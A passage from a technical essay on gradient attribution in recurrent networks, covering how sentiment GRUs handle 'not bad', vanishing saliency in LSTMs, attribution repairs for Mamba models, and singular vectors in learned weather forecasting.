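There are also reasons to check each network for a line attractor instead of assuming one. The vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) studied a related task, in which a cue selects which of two noisy inputs the network should add up. Networks usually learn line attractors for this task, but training can also produce solutions that do not run along slow points. Aligned gradients are also not enough to establish that a network has learned to count. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that sensitivities to past inputs occupy few directions even in untrained networks, including those where the size of the sensitivities stays stable.

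The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the original, so the poor accuracy comes from the approximation rather than from a lack of expressive power. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) add in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* that it is often unclear which fixed point to expand around. They train the network together with a second model that picks the expansion point. Like gradient flossing, this method can't explain a network that is already in use.

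Gradient attribution avoids this problem because it multiplies the Jacobians at the states and words that actually occurred. The eigenmodes explain why that product has a dominant direction, but they are not a substitute for computing the product.

### Words that change how the next word is read

The gated networks beat the bag-of-words model on Yelp by a couple of points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected they had missed a mechanism for phrases like "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for this mechanism, mainly in a GRU that classified 95.84% of Yelp reviews correctly. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. The other gated networks lost a similar amount, but the vanilla network did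 not.

To find the words responsible, they started the GRU on the line, gave it one of the 10,000 most common words, and measured how much the input Jacobian B changed, repeating this for each word. Most words had little effect, but a few changed B a lot, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". "Zero" did too, which makes sense given the phrase "zero stars".

Such a modifier pushes the state off the line, and it takes 5 to 10 steps to return. During that time B is different, so the next word has a different effect. After "extremely", positive and negative words both have a stronger effect. After "not", positive words shift toward negative and negative words toward positive. Two components explain 96.2% of the variance in these deflections, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

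The deflections are not visible in the first two principal components of the hidden states. Yet when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier components from the state at every step, the GRU lost about as much accuracy as it did from shuffling the words. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. So a few directions that have little variance and hold information only briefly account for most of the accuracy the network gains from word order.

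They also trained a GRU on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the values of the next four. Removing a single fast-decaying mode from the state destroyed the effect of "extremely", and removing one pair of modes did the same for "not". A long Jacobian product loses these modes early.

Next, they added what they had learned to the bag-of-words model, with 400 modifier words whose influence decays exponentially over the following words.

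| Model | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| With modifiers that rescale the usual word weights | 94.76% |
| With modifiers that have their own word weights | 95.40% |
| With special treatment of beginnings and endings as well | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The last of these models recovers 91% of the GRU's advantage, and modifiers alone recover about 81%. The rest comes from a word's position in the review. The GRU's initial state lies off the line and acts like "extremely", so the first words count for more. Words near the end also count for more, because part of their effect takes up to 50 tokens to fade. A one-mode attribution misses both effects, but they are small. Removing the first lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, and removing the second lowered it by 0.05.

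The GRU beats the bag-of-words model by only 2.3 points, but that is about a third of the bag-of-words model's error rate. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four networks in the 2019 study, but in the 2020 study the LSTM beat it by 91.6% to 89.5%.

### What happens to "not bad"

Suppose a review contains the phrase "not bad" and then goes on for another hundred words. In the slowest mode of the linearized network, "bad" gets its usual negative score and "not" gets whatever small score it has on its own, so the phrase gets a negative score overall.

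Including the faster modes would not fix this. In a linear network, each word's contribution is independent of the others, however many modes we keep. The effect of "not" on "bad" comes from the change in B when the state leaves the line. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximated this change as

B(h) ≈ B(h\*) + (m·(h − h\*))A

where m is a modifier direction and A is a fixed matrix. One such term captures 83% of the variation in B across modifier words, and three capture 98%. The second term is a product of something "not" does to the state and something that depends on "bad", and no expansion around a single fixed point to first order contains it.

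The full gradient contains the effect of the negation. When we backpropagate from the end of the review, the gradient has mostly collapsed onto ℓ₁ by the time it reaches "bad". To score "bad", we multiply this gradient by the input Jacobian at the state just after "not", so the score already includes the negation. The gradient then passes through the Jacobian of the step that processed "bad" to reach "not". Because the effect of "bad" depends on how far the state is from the line, this Jacobian adds a component along m to the gradient, and "not" gets a score through that component.

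The hundred words after "not bad" do little harm, because the network has already turned the phrase into a position on the line, and the slowest mode preserves that position. The distance between "not" and the word it modifies is what matters. After ten tokens, the two modifier components have fallen to about 2% and 10% of their initial strength. The gradient for "not" correctly fades with them, because by then the network has almost stopped applying the negation.

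Suppose, for example, that "bad" contributes −1 on its own, "not" contributes 0, and the combination adds 1.5, so that "not bad" contributes 0.5 in total. Blanking a word sets its input to zero.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest mode only | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Blanking one word at a time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from a blank input | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

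Gradient times input is faithful in the sense that each word's score matches the effect of blanking that word. But it counts the interaction between the words twice, once for each word, so its scores add up to 2, although blanking the whole phrase would change the output by only 0.5. Integrated gradients give each word half of the interaction, so the scores add up to 0.5, and "bad" gets a slightly negative score.

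None of these methods reports the interaction as a separate quantity. We can compute it from four runs, with both words, each word alone, and neither, as 0.5 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 1.5. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) instead applies integrated gradients twice, which gives a score for every pair of words. For "this movie was not bad", a transformer that correctly predicted a positive sentiment had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network that got the sentence wrong had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". A pair's score may not include the whole interaction, since in the example above the pair would get only half of the 1.5 and the individual words would get the rest.

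Real LSTMs show the same mixing of a word with its context. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, looked at the phrase "used to be my favorite" in a Yelp review. "Favorite" is strongly positive on its own, but gradient times input, integrated gradients and blanking all scored it as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, but I think the methods measure something other than the word's sentiment on its own. Blanking intervenes on the network, so if it also scores "favorite" as neutral or negative, the gradient reflects what the word does in that phrase.

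Their own method, contextual decomposition, splits the LSTM's output into a part that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part that involves other words. It scored "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. Subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase gives an interaction score, which clearly separated positive negations like "isn't a bad film" from negative ones like "isn't very interesting".

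They also compared word scores with the weights of a bag-of-words model. If the slowest mode were the whole mechanism, the two should agree closely. For gradient times input, the correlation was only 0.34 on Yelp and 0.38 on the Stanford data. Part of the gap is probably due to context, since blanking reached only 0.36 on Yelp. Part may arise because they differentiated the predicted probability, whose slope becomes tiny when the network classifies a review confidently, so the same word gets a smaller score in those reviews.

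The full gradient can therefore recover "not bad" in principle. The approximation behind that conclusion fits the GRU's input Jacobian well, but it was fitted at zero input, and a real word can push the gates onto flatter parts of their curves. Deletion tests on another LSTM suggest that the errors can be substantial. When Arras and colleagues removed the words with the highest gradient-times-input scores, accuracy changed only 66% as much as when they chose words by the effect of blanking each one.

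### Short windows instead of one long product

The modifier study worked because it examined the few steps in which "not" was active, rather than only the final output. Time-resolved circuit discovery generalizes this approach. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (ICML 2026) combines windowed ablation with linearization along the path the hidden state takes. The ablation disables units for a short stretch of time and measures the effect on the output, while the linearization estimates how strongly the units influence one another at each moment.

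In synthetic tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the right circuits with high precision and was more robust than selecting units by correlation. An earlier paper, *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, describes two such tests. One used a ring attractor, which stores an angle much as a line attractor stores a number, and the other required inferring hidden states from noisy observations. In a third task, a network had to store and switch memories according to a changing context. During a context switch, the circuit that held the memory stayed stable while a separate gating circuit reorganized.

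That arrangement resembles the one in the sentiment networks, where the line attractor holds the running total and short-lived deflections control how the next word changes it. The memory would dominate a Jacobian product over the whole sequence, but over a few steps the fast modes have not yet decayed and can still appear in the product. An ablation can also detect effects that saturation hides from the gradient.

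The 2026 paper also applied the method to anatomically constrained networks trained on recordings from the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. It found that VIP neurons, a type of inhibitory cell, contribute to processing unexpected stimuli at specific times, which static analyses had not revealed.

Neither paper tested a sentiment network, but the findings above suggest a simple experiment. Removing the modifier components between "not" and "bad" should make the phrase negative again, while removing them twenty words later should change almost nothing. It would be better to remove directions than single units, since the modifier components can be spread over many units. Unlike a saliency map, this method doesn't directly score each word's effect on the final rating. To get those scores, we would still have to connect the windows, either by multiplying their Jacobians or by changing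 the word and rerunning the network to the end.

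## Gated and state-space networks, where early inputs lose their scores

The LSTM that classified Yelp reviews kept most of a word's effect until the end of the review, because training had given it one very slow mode. Many other gated networks produce saliency maps (heat maps of the size of each input's derivative) that are blank except for the last few steps. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. When the early steps are blank, the network may be ignoring those inputs, or the gradient may be missing their effect. The paper's experiments include examples that suggest each explanation.

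### The forget gate

Besides the hidden state h, an LSTM has a separate memory, the cell state c. It updates them with

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ c̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and c̃ is the candidate for new content. The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from x(t) and h(t−1).

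To explain vanishing saliency, Ismail and colleagues differentiate h(t) with respect to h(t−1). Most of the resulting terms contain a recurrent weight matrix, and they drop these terms on the grounds that they vanish over long horizons if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one. This leaves

∂h(t)/∂h(t−1) ≈ o(t) ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c(t))) ⊙ f(t)

so the forget gate controls how much saliency survives.

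That conclusion is right, but the formula makes the LSTM look far more forgetful than it is. It applies the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step, whereas the old cell state enters the new one multiplied by f alone. The other two factors matter only once, when the network reads the cell at the end:

∂h(T)/∂c(k) ≈ o(T) ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c(T))) ⊙ f(T) ⊙ ⋯ ⊙ f(k+1)

Suppose the forget gate is always 0.99, the output gate 0.5 and the slope 0.8. Over 100 steps, the approximation of Ismail and colleagues gives a gradient of about 10⁻⁴⁰, while the direct path gives 0.15. Lowering the forget gate to 0.9 reduces the direct path's gradient to 0.00001. An LSTM can therefore carry a gradient across 100 steps, but only if training has set some of its forget gates close to one.

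Each cell has its own forget gate, so over a long horizon the gradient also concentrates on the cells that forget most slowly, which act as the dominant mode. The experiments measured only the location and strength of saliency. They did not compare the gradients of different outputs for the same input, so they provide no evidence about directional collapse.

### A planted signal

Ismail and colleagues built artificial series of 100 time steps with 100 features each, filled with Gaussian noise of unit variance. They added 1 to a fixed block of steps and features for the positive class and subtracted 1 from it for the negative class. The block lay in steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100. Nothing else distinguished the classes, so a network that classifies well must be using the block.

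Their main measure of overlap, the weighted Jaccard similarity, compares the saliency R of each entry with the absolute value of the data:

overlap = Σ min(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ) / Σ max(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ)

The table gives the overlap for each network, with its accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Early signal | Middle signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
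| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The plain LSTM's zero overlap for the early signal is weak evidence against gradients. The network's accuracy was 53.4%, barely better than guessing, so it had probably never learned to use the early block, and a blank map would be correct. The middle signal is stronger evidence, because the overlap was still zero even though the LSTM got 98.6% of the series right and so must have used steps 30 to 70.

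It is less clear how much of that zero comes from distance in time, because the overlap also depends on the overall size of the gradients. A map with exactly the right shape scores almost zero if its values are a thousand times too small. The paper also measures each map's distance from the ideal map. A map of zeros scores exactly 1 on this measure, and the LSTM's map for the middle signal scored 1.003, so its values were nearly zero everywhere, including at the end. Distance in time could explain this, but a very confident classifier could also have gradients this small if its output has saturated.

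The pooled network's results support this doubt. Max pooling takes each hidden unit's largest value over the whole series, so the readout has a direct path to every step. The network classified almost perfectly wherever the signal was, but its overlap was near zero in all three places. A long Jacobian product cannot be the cause of that low overlap. Even the best networks scored only about 0.1, partly because the formula compares the map with data that contain noise everywhere, so a perfect map would also score well below 1.

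### Brain scans and a better test

A test on brain scans avoids most of these problems. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify which task a person was performing in the scanner from the activity of brain regions over time, using functional MRI recordings from the Human Connectome Project. In one experiment, each series had a task period followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, so those periods contain no usable information about the task.

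More than 70% of the features in the LSTM's most salient tenth nevertheless came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. Removing the features that a network with input-cell attention had marked as salient lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM was therefore relying on earlier activity that its own gradients ranked too low.

This saliency map is wrong about what the classifier relies on, but it may still correctly show how the output responds to small changes in the input. An LSTM can respond strongly to a slight disturbance in its latest inputs even when those inputs carry no information about the class. The gradient measures that response, which is different from what researchers want to know when they read the map as a list of brain regions involved in the task.

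### Changing the network to get a better map

Input-cell attention, the remedy in the 2019 paper, gives every step of the LSTM access to all inputs so far. At step t, a small network assigns weights to x(1) through x(t), and the cell receives weighted sums of them instead of x(t) alone. The last step then has a direct path to the first input, so the gradient can reach it without passing through every forget gate in between. When Ismail and colleagues applied the attention only in the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer than in a plain LSTM but still faded.

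The resulting network isn't always a better classifier. When the signal's position varied from series to series, it had the highest overlap of the networks in the main comparison, 0.104, but its accuracy was only 77.6%. An LSTM with ordinary self-attention over its hidden states reached 100% accuracy with an overlap of 0.060.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, change the training but not the architecture. For each example, they find the input features with the smallest gradients and replace them, using random values for images and time series. They then add to the usual classification loss a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the original and masked inputs. To keep this penalty low, the network has to become insensitive to the features with the smallest gradients.

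They report that this reduces vanishing saliency in recurrent networks. The procedure roughly tripled the training time of an image classifier, from 118 epochs of 24 seconds to 124 epochs of 75 seconds. If the forget gates give early inputs in a long sequence small gradients at the start of training, the procedure will mask those inputs and reward the network for ignoring them.

Like gradient flossing, both remedies produce a new model, so the new map does not explain a network already in use. The scan experiment suggests that the new model could still help researchers guess which inputs to remove from the original.

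### State-space models and their internal clock

State-space models are recurrent networks whose state update is linear in the state. Mamba, the best-known recent family, is "selective", meaning that its update depends on the current input. Yu and Erichson (2025), in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, write the update for each channel (one coordinate of the input vector, with a small state of its own) as

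h(t) = Ā(t) h(t−1) + B̄(t) x(t)

The matrix Ā(t) is diagonal, with entries exp(−λₙΔ(t)), where λₙ > 0 is a fixed rate for the n-th state entry. The step size Δ(t) is softplus(w·x(t) + b), where softplus is a smooth function that is near zero for very negative arguments and close to the identity for large positive ones. The output is a linear readout C(t)h(t), and B̄ and C also depend on the input.

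Because Ā is diagonal, the entries of the state do not mix. Over a stretch of steps, entry n shrinks by a factor of exp(−λₙτ), where τ is the sum of the step sizes, which depend on the input. The entry with the smallest rate, λ₁, decays most slowly, and its size relative to entry n grows by a factor of exp((λₙ − λ₁)τ). In the derivation of directional collapse, τ replaces the number of steps.

Two entries might have rates 0.1 and 1 over a horizon of 1,000 steps. If the step size is 0.001 throughout, τ is 1 and the entries keep 90% and 37% of their values, so both still contribute to the gradient. If the step size is 0.01, τ is 10 and they keep 37% and 0.005%, so practically only the slower one contributes. The same trained layer can therefore keep several directions for one text but only one for another of the same length.

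*Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) uses the term "freeze time" for the favorable case, in which the model keeps its step sizes near zero between an important input and the point where that input is used. If the average step size over every relevant interval instead stays above some positive constant, the input's influence decays exponentially with distance. Freezing can fail when the layer that sets the step size cannot reliably distinguish relevant inputs from irrelevant ones.

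A diagonal matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, so within one layer these products never amplify before they decay. A full Mamba model stacks many layers, and the state of a lower layer helps set the input, and therefore the step size, of the layer above. The Jacobian of all the states together is therefore block-triangular. Its eigenvalues at each step are still the decay factors of the individual entries, but it is no longer normal, so its products can temporarily amplify.

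### One large input can erase the rest

The dependence on the input can be extreme. Yu and Erichson define the relative influence of input k as the norm of the Jacobian of the final output with respect to x(k), divided by the sum of these norms over all inputs. They then multiply a single input x(k₀) by a growing factor c.

If w·x(k₀) is positive, the step size grows with c and the decay factor becomes exponentially small, so the relative influence of all earlier inputs falls faster than any power of c. If w·x(k₀) is negative, the step size goes to zero, and the influence of the large input itself falls faster than any power of c. In S4D, an earlier state-space model with fixed step sizes, the relative influences do not depend on the input.

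At least for a single layer, such a vanished score is accurate when w·x(k₀) is positive but misleading when it is negative. In the positive case, the tiny decay factor multiplies whatever the earlier inputs left in the state, so even large changes to those inputs have almost no effect. In the negative case, the layer skips the large input, and the gradient is zero because softplus is flat there. Reversing the input's sign would switch the step size back on and erase the memory of everything before it, an effect the gradient doesn't reflect, as with the saturated tanh unit.

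An experiment confirms the forgetting. The network receives a first vector, a run of zeros and a last vector, and has to output the size of the first. Mamba's recurrent unit failed when the first vector was small and the last was large, but S4D did not. Normalization layers reduce the problem in practice by limiting the size of the inputs. Yu and Erichson propose a different unit, which, like input-cell attention, changes the model itself. It splits the input into blocks with separate step sizes and adds a bias that does not depend on the input. With enough blocks, some will almost always retain earlier inputs when others lose them, and the bound on the influence of those inputs falls only as 1/c².

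### Why gradient times input fails in Mamba

Gradient times input also fails in Mamba for a reason that has little to do with how long the state remembers. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) check whether the total score stays the same as it passes back from layer to layer, a property called conservation. They find three places where the total changes.

The activation function SiLU is y = x·σ(x), where σ is the logistic sigmoid. Multiplying its derivative by x gives a score of xσ(x) + x²σ′(x), which exceeds the output by x²σ′(x). For x = 2, the output is 1.76 but the score is 2.18. For x = −2, the output is −0.24 but the score is +0.18, which has the wrong sign.

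Another is the gate that multiplies the recurrent output by a second function of the same input. If both factors are proportional to x, their product is proportional to x², and x times its derivative is twice the output. The same double counting occurred with "not bad", where both words got full credit for their interaction. The last is the selective recurrence. The input enters the state directly, but it also changes the state update through Ā and B̄ and the readout through C, and the gradient adds these indirect effects to the direct one.

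MambaLRP corrects the scores by holding some quantities constant during the backward pass: σ(x) in SiLU; Ā, B̄ and C in the recurrence; and half of each gated product. The model's forward computation does not change, and the method takes about as much computation as gradient times input.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this by removing inputs in order of their scores. They compared the output curve from removing the least relevant inputs first with the curve from removing the most relevant first. A larger area between the two curves indicates a more faithful ranking, and a random ranking gives an area of about zero.

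| Method | Film review sentences, Mamba-130M | ImageNet photographs, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.078 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.857 | 1.217 |
| MambaLRP without the recurrence repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| MambaLRP without the gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |

Gradient times input did about as well as chance, but on short medical biographies with a 2.8-billion-parameter model it did clearly worse, scoring −1.434 against 7.083 for MambaLRP. The repair to the recurrence matters most, which fits the idea that the indirect effects overwhelm the direct one.

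These failures occur on single sentences, so a very long horizon can't be the cause. The repairs don't undo decay, because relevance still travels back through the same product of decay factors when Ā is held constant. An input that the state has forgotten therefore still gets a low score along that path. A method that holds the step size constant also gives a word no credit for making the layer forget what came before, even when that is the word's main role.

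MambaLRP can find distant inputs when the model uses them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave Mamba-130M 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and had it generate ten more tokens for each. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but others were spread over the whole context. In one example, the model generated 1972 as the year of an album's release, and earlier dates in the text received high scores. In another test, a larger Mamba had to retrieve a passkey hidden among repeated filler sentences. The highest-scoring tokens matched the passkey's position at various depths and context lengths. Early inputs can therefore keep their scores in a selective network, provided that its step sizes stay small enough for the state to decay slowly.

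### Scores that add up and still mispredict

Conservation makes some errors easy to detect, but scores that add up to the correct total can still be poor predictors of what interventions will do. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) demonstrates this for VMamba, an image classifier that scans each picture in four directions with selective recurrences.

Their method explains the difference between the class score for an image and the class score for a reference, such as random noise. When two factors of a product both differ from their reference values, it splits the interaction equally between them. The decay factor that carries relevance back through each step is the average of its values for the image and the reference. In a high-precision check at 138 points inside the smaller model, the relevance summed to the score difference to within a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁵. The sum of gradient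 times input was typically off by 82%, and MambaLRP's sum by 31%, though part of that gap comes from constant terms that cancel in the comparison with a reference.

When pixels were replaced with the mean color, MambaLIFT ranked them slightly better than MambaLRP, scoring 4.16 against 3.88 on the same kind of measure as before. With blurred replacements, the advantage almost disappeared.

Kakati and Puhan also split the relevance among mechanisms and compared each share with the effect of resetting that mechanism to its reference value. Within single blocks, the rank correlations between relevance and effect ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, and those for the memory carried by the recurrent state were slightly negative. Over the whole network, with noise as the reference, memory was assigned 30% of the difference in class score. Yet when the intervention stopped the state from carrying that difference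 forward, the class score rose by 29% of the same difference.

As with "not bad", part of the reason is that an equal split credits each factor with half of their interaction, but resetting either factor removes all of it. In VMamba, later layers then respond nonlinearly to each reset, which can reverse the sign of its effect. The relevance and the effects agreed to within 0.14% for very small changes, so the disagreement comes from the size of the intervention, not from a bookkeeping error.

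Conservation also does not determine how much relevance to carry across time. Using only the image's decay factors, or only the reference's, conserves the total just as exactly as using their average. The resulting maps had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.54, respectively, with the map from the averaged factors. Several plausible backward products can therefore pass every check on the total and still differ in which parts of the image they mark as important. Other relevance rules have a worse defect, because they give nearly the same map whatever output they are used to explain.

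### Sensitivity to the weights

The LSTM that failed on the early signal raises a question about training, since no attribution method can find a memory that the network never acquired. Preventing gradients from vanishing or exploding is not enough to make such memories easy to learn, according to Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*. They study the simplest possible memory,

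h(t+1) = λh(t) + x(t+1)

with λ between 0 and 1, so the network is stable. The derivative of the state with respect to an input k steps back is λᵏ, which never exceeds one. But the network applies λ at every step, so a small change in λ affects the state once for every step it remembers. For independent inputs of unit variance,

E[h²] = 1/(1 − λ²) and E[(dh/dλ)²] = (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³

Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the memory about ten times as long. The typical size of the state grows from 2.3 to 7.1, while its typical sensitivity to λ grows from 16 to about 500. Zucchet and Orvieto call this growth in sensitivity the curse of memory.

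The remedies are to scale down the inputs as λ approaches one and to train a parameter ν that changes λ more finely there, for example through λ = exp(−exp(ν)). With inputs scaled by √(1 − λ²), and that scale treated as fixed, the typical sensitivity to ν barely grows, from 0.67 at λ = 0.9 to 0.70 at λ = 0.99. State-space models and gated networks contain similar mechanisms. Diagonal recurrences help further because they confine the high sensitivity to a few parameters, for which an optimizer can use smaller steps. The analysis does not strictly cover Mamba, whose step sizes vary, but Zucchet and Orvieto expect the same qualitative behavior.

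This matters for attribution when researchers score weights instead of inputs. Two networks can compute exactly the same function, one storing λ and the other ν, yet the gradient with respect to the stored weight will be extremely large in one and ordinary in the other for the same memory. Input scores are the same in both networks, because changing how the weights are stored does not change the inputs.

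### When decay matters for learning

A vanished gradient does not always prevent learning either. In *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, Jiang (2026) measures "state credit", the gradient of the training loss with respect to an earlier hidden state. Gradient attribution uses the same backward computation but starts from the output instead of the loss.

In one of the tasks compared in the experiments, the network applies a fixed table of state transitions to a sequence of symbols and receives feedback after every symbol. In another, it reads a new list of pairs in each example, such as letters and numbers, and later has to recall which number went with a given letter. After about 895 positions, practically none of the credit remained in the transition task, while 82% of its norm remained in the recall task. The network could still learn the transition task from nearby feedback,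 because the same rule applies at every position.

Jiang tested how much the distant paths mattered by cutting the gradient every 128 positions while keeping all the losses. Accuracy on the recall task was 96.3% with the full gradient and 0.6% with the cuts. A mistake in storing a pair shows up only at a later question, so nearby feedback could not replace the distant gradient.

Whether a zero score for early symbols in the transition task is correct depends on the machine. In Jiang's small illustrative table, the current symbol alone determines the next state, so early symbols do not affect the final answer and a zero score is correct. In a machine that tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd, flipping any early symbol flips the answer, but a network that stores this state in saturated units could have the same zero gradient. Only changing the symbol would reveal the difference.

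Jiang's remedy, Credit Stabilization through Time, divides the sequence into chunks and multiplies the credit by a positive number at the chunk boundaries to keep the credit's norm near a reference value. It leaves the forward computation unchanged. In a task where each example supplies its own transition table, the method raised accuracy by an average of 6.58 percentage points at lengths of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. In language modeling, it lowered the loss in all 14 comparisons.

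Using the same rescaling to explain a model's output would be a mistake. With a single output at the end, multiplying the gradient at each boundary only raises all the scores in the earlier chunks by a common factor, which would make forgotten inputs look important. Part of the purpose of attribution is to show how low an early input's score is relative to the others.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models (2025)* offers another explanation for why recurrent models fail on long sequences. According to its "unexplored states hypothesis", a long sequence drives the model into states it never reached while training on short ones. The study covers Mamba and three other recurrent architectures. If the hypothesis is right, computing a saliency map for a text far beyond the training length involves multiplying Jacobians at these unfamiliar states. A missing early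 score could then accurately reflect the model's failure on the long text, and the same input might receive a substantial score in a shorter one.

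## Weather models, where forecasters look for the dominant modes on purpose

A weather forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of the atmosphere, and some patterns of error in that estimate grow much faster than others. Ensemble forecasters have computed the fastest-growing patterns since 1992, because those errors are the most likely to ruin a forecast. These patterns are the input directions v₁, v₂, … of the Jacobian product, onto which gradients also collapse.

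### How a forecast feeds on its own output

GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, takes two global states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. For a longer forecast, it takes its own prediction as input, together with the state before it. A ten-day forecast therefore applies the same network 40 times. The hidden state is a pair of atmospheres, (x(t), x(t−1)), and the Jacobian of one step has the block rows

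(A, B) and (I, 0)

where A and B are the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the newer and the older state, and the identity matrix I copies the newer state into the older slot. Except in special cases, this matrix is non-normal.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, measure forecast error as the weighted squared difference from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. They average this error over all T steps of the forecast. If e(τ) is the error after τ steps, W contains the weights and P(τ) is the Jacobian product over τ steps, the gradient with respect to the starting pair is

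(2/T) · [P(1)ᵀW e(1) + P(2)ᵀW e(2) + ⋯ + P(T)ᵀW e(T)]

The sum includes products over both short and long horizons, so even if the longest product has collapsed onto one direction, the shorter ones can still contribute other directions.

Meteorologists call the program that runs this backward calculation an adjoint model. For physics-based models, they have traditionally written the adjoint by hand and maintained it alongside the forecast code. For learned models, automatic differentiation provides it with little extra effort.

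### Singular vectors in ensemble forecasting

An ensemble forecast runs the model from many slightly different starting states and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results. Random noise turned out to be a poor way to create those differences. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, recalls that Tony Hollingsworth tried it at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The model's artificial smoothing damped the noise exponentially, when it should have grown as in the butterfly effect.

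Palmer found the alternative through what looked like a bug. In a simplified model, small disturbances grew faster on one large-scale flow over the Pacific and North America than on the opposite flow, even though the first flow had the smaller leading eigenvalue. This happened because wind shear makes the Jacobians non-normal, so the eigenvalues do not limit short-term growth.

Forecasters therefore look for the starting error δ that grows most over a fixed period, which means maximizing

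|Pδ|² / |δ|² = (δᵀPᵀPδ) / (δᵀδ)

The solution is v₁, the leading eigenvector of PᵀP, and the next eigenvectors give further patterns at right angles to it. The matrix P is far too large to write down, but the Lanczos algorithm needs only the products of P and Pᵀ with vectors, which a linearized forecast model and its adjoint compute. Early calculations used a period of two days. ECMWF made singular vectors the basis of its operational ensemble in late 1992. In a later test with the ensemble of about 2017, removing the singular vectors still left the spread too small.

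The US weather service chose a different method, called breeding, which repeatedly lets a disturbance grow and rescales it to find the pattern that errors turn into. Singular vectors are instead the patterns from which errors grow most. At ECMWF, these patterns started out smaller than ordinary weather systems and grew to their size or larger. Palmer preferred singular vectors because observations correct large-scale errors well but leave small-scale ones, so the errors in a new starting state should be small in scale. Gradients also converge on the patterns from which errors grow.

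Singular vectors also depend on how we measure the size of an error. A state contains temperatures and winds, so comparing two errors requires converting kelvins and meters per second to a common unit, and ECMWF used energy. A sensitivity map has the same problem if it ranks a temperature against a wind. Palmer considers this dependence on the choice of measure a strength, because the likely errors in the starting state provide a natural scale.

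The dominant modes also change with the weather, so an error pattern that was harmless last week may grow explosively today.

### Singular vectors without an adjoint

In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, Winkler and Denhard (2025) compute singular vectors using only ordinary forecasts. They add random noise to the day's atmospheric state, run the model for 24 hours and subtract the unperturbed forecast. The difference approximates the noise multiplied by P. They remove the part that lies along patterns already tried, rescale the remainder and use it as the next disturbance.

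After enough rounds, the runs determine a matrix H = QᵀPQ, where the columns of Q are the patterns tried. H is small enough for a standard singular value decomposition, and multiplying its singular vectors by Q turns them into patterns of wind and temperature.

They applied the method to the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned model, every day for three months. Each run started from 8 noise patterns and lasted 12 rounds, which gave 96 patterns in a space of about 13 million variables. In a typical spectrum, the leading singular value was clearly larger than the rest, and a little under a third of the values exceeded one. Random noise shrank sharply in the first forecast step and took about four days to regain its original size, whereas the singular vectors grew from the start.

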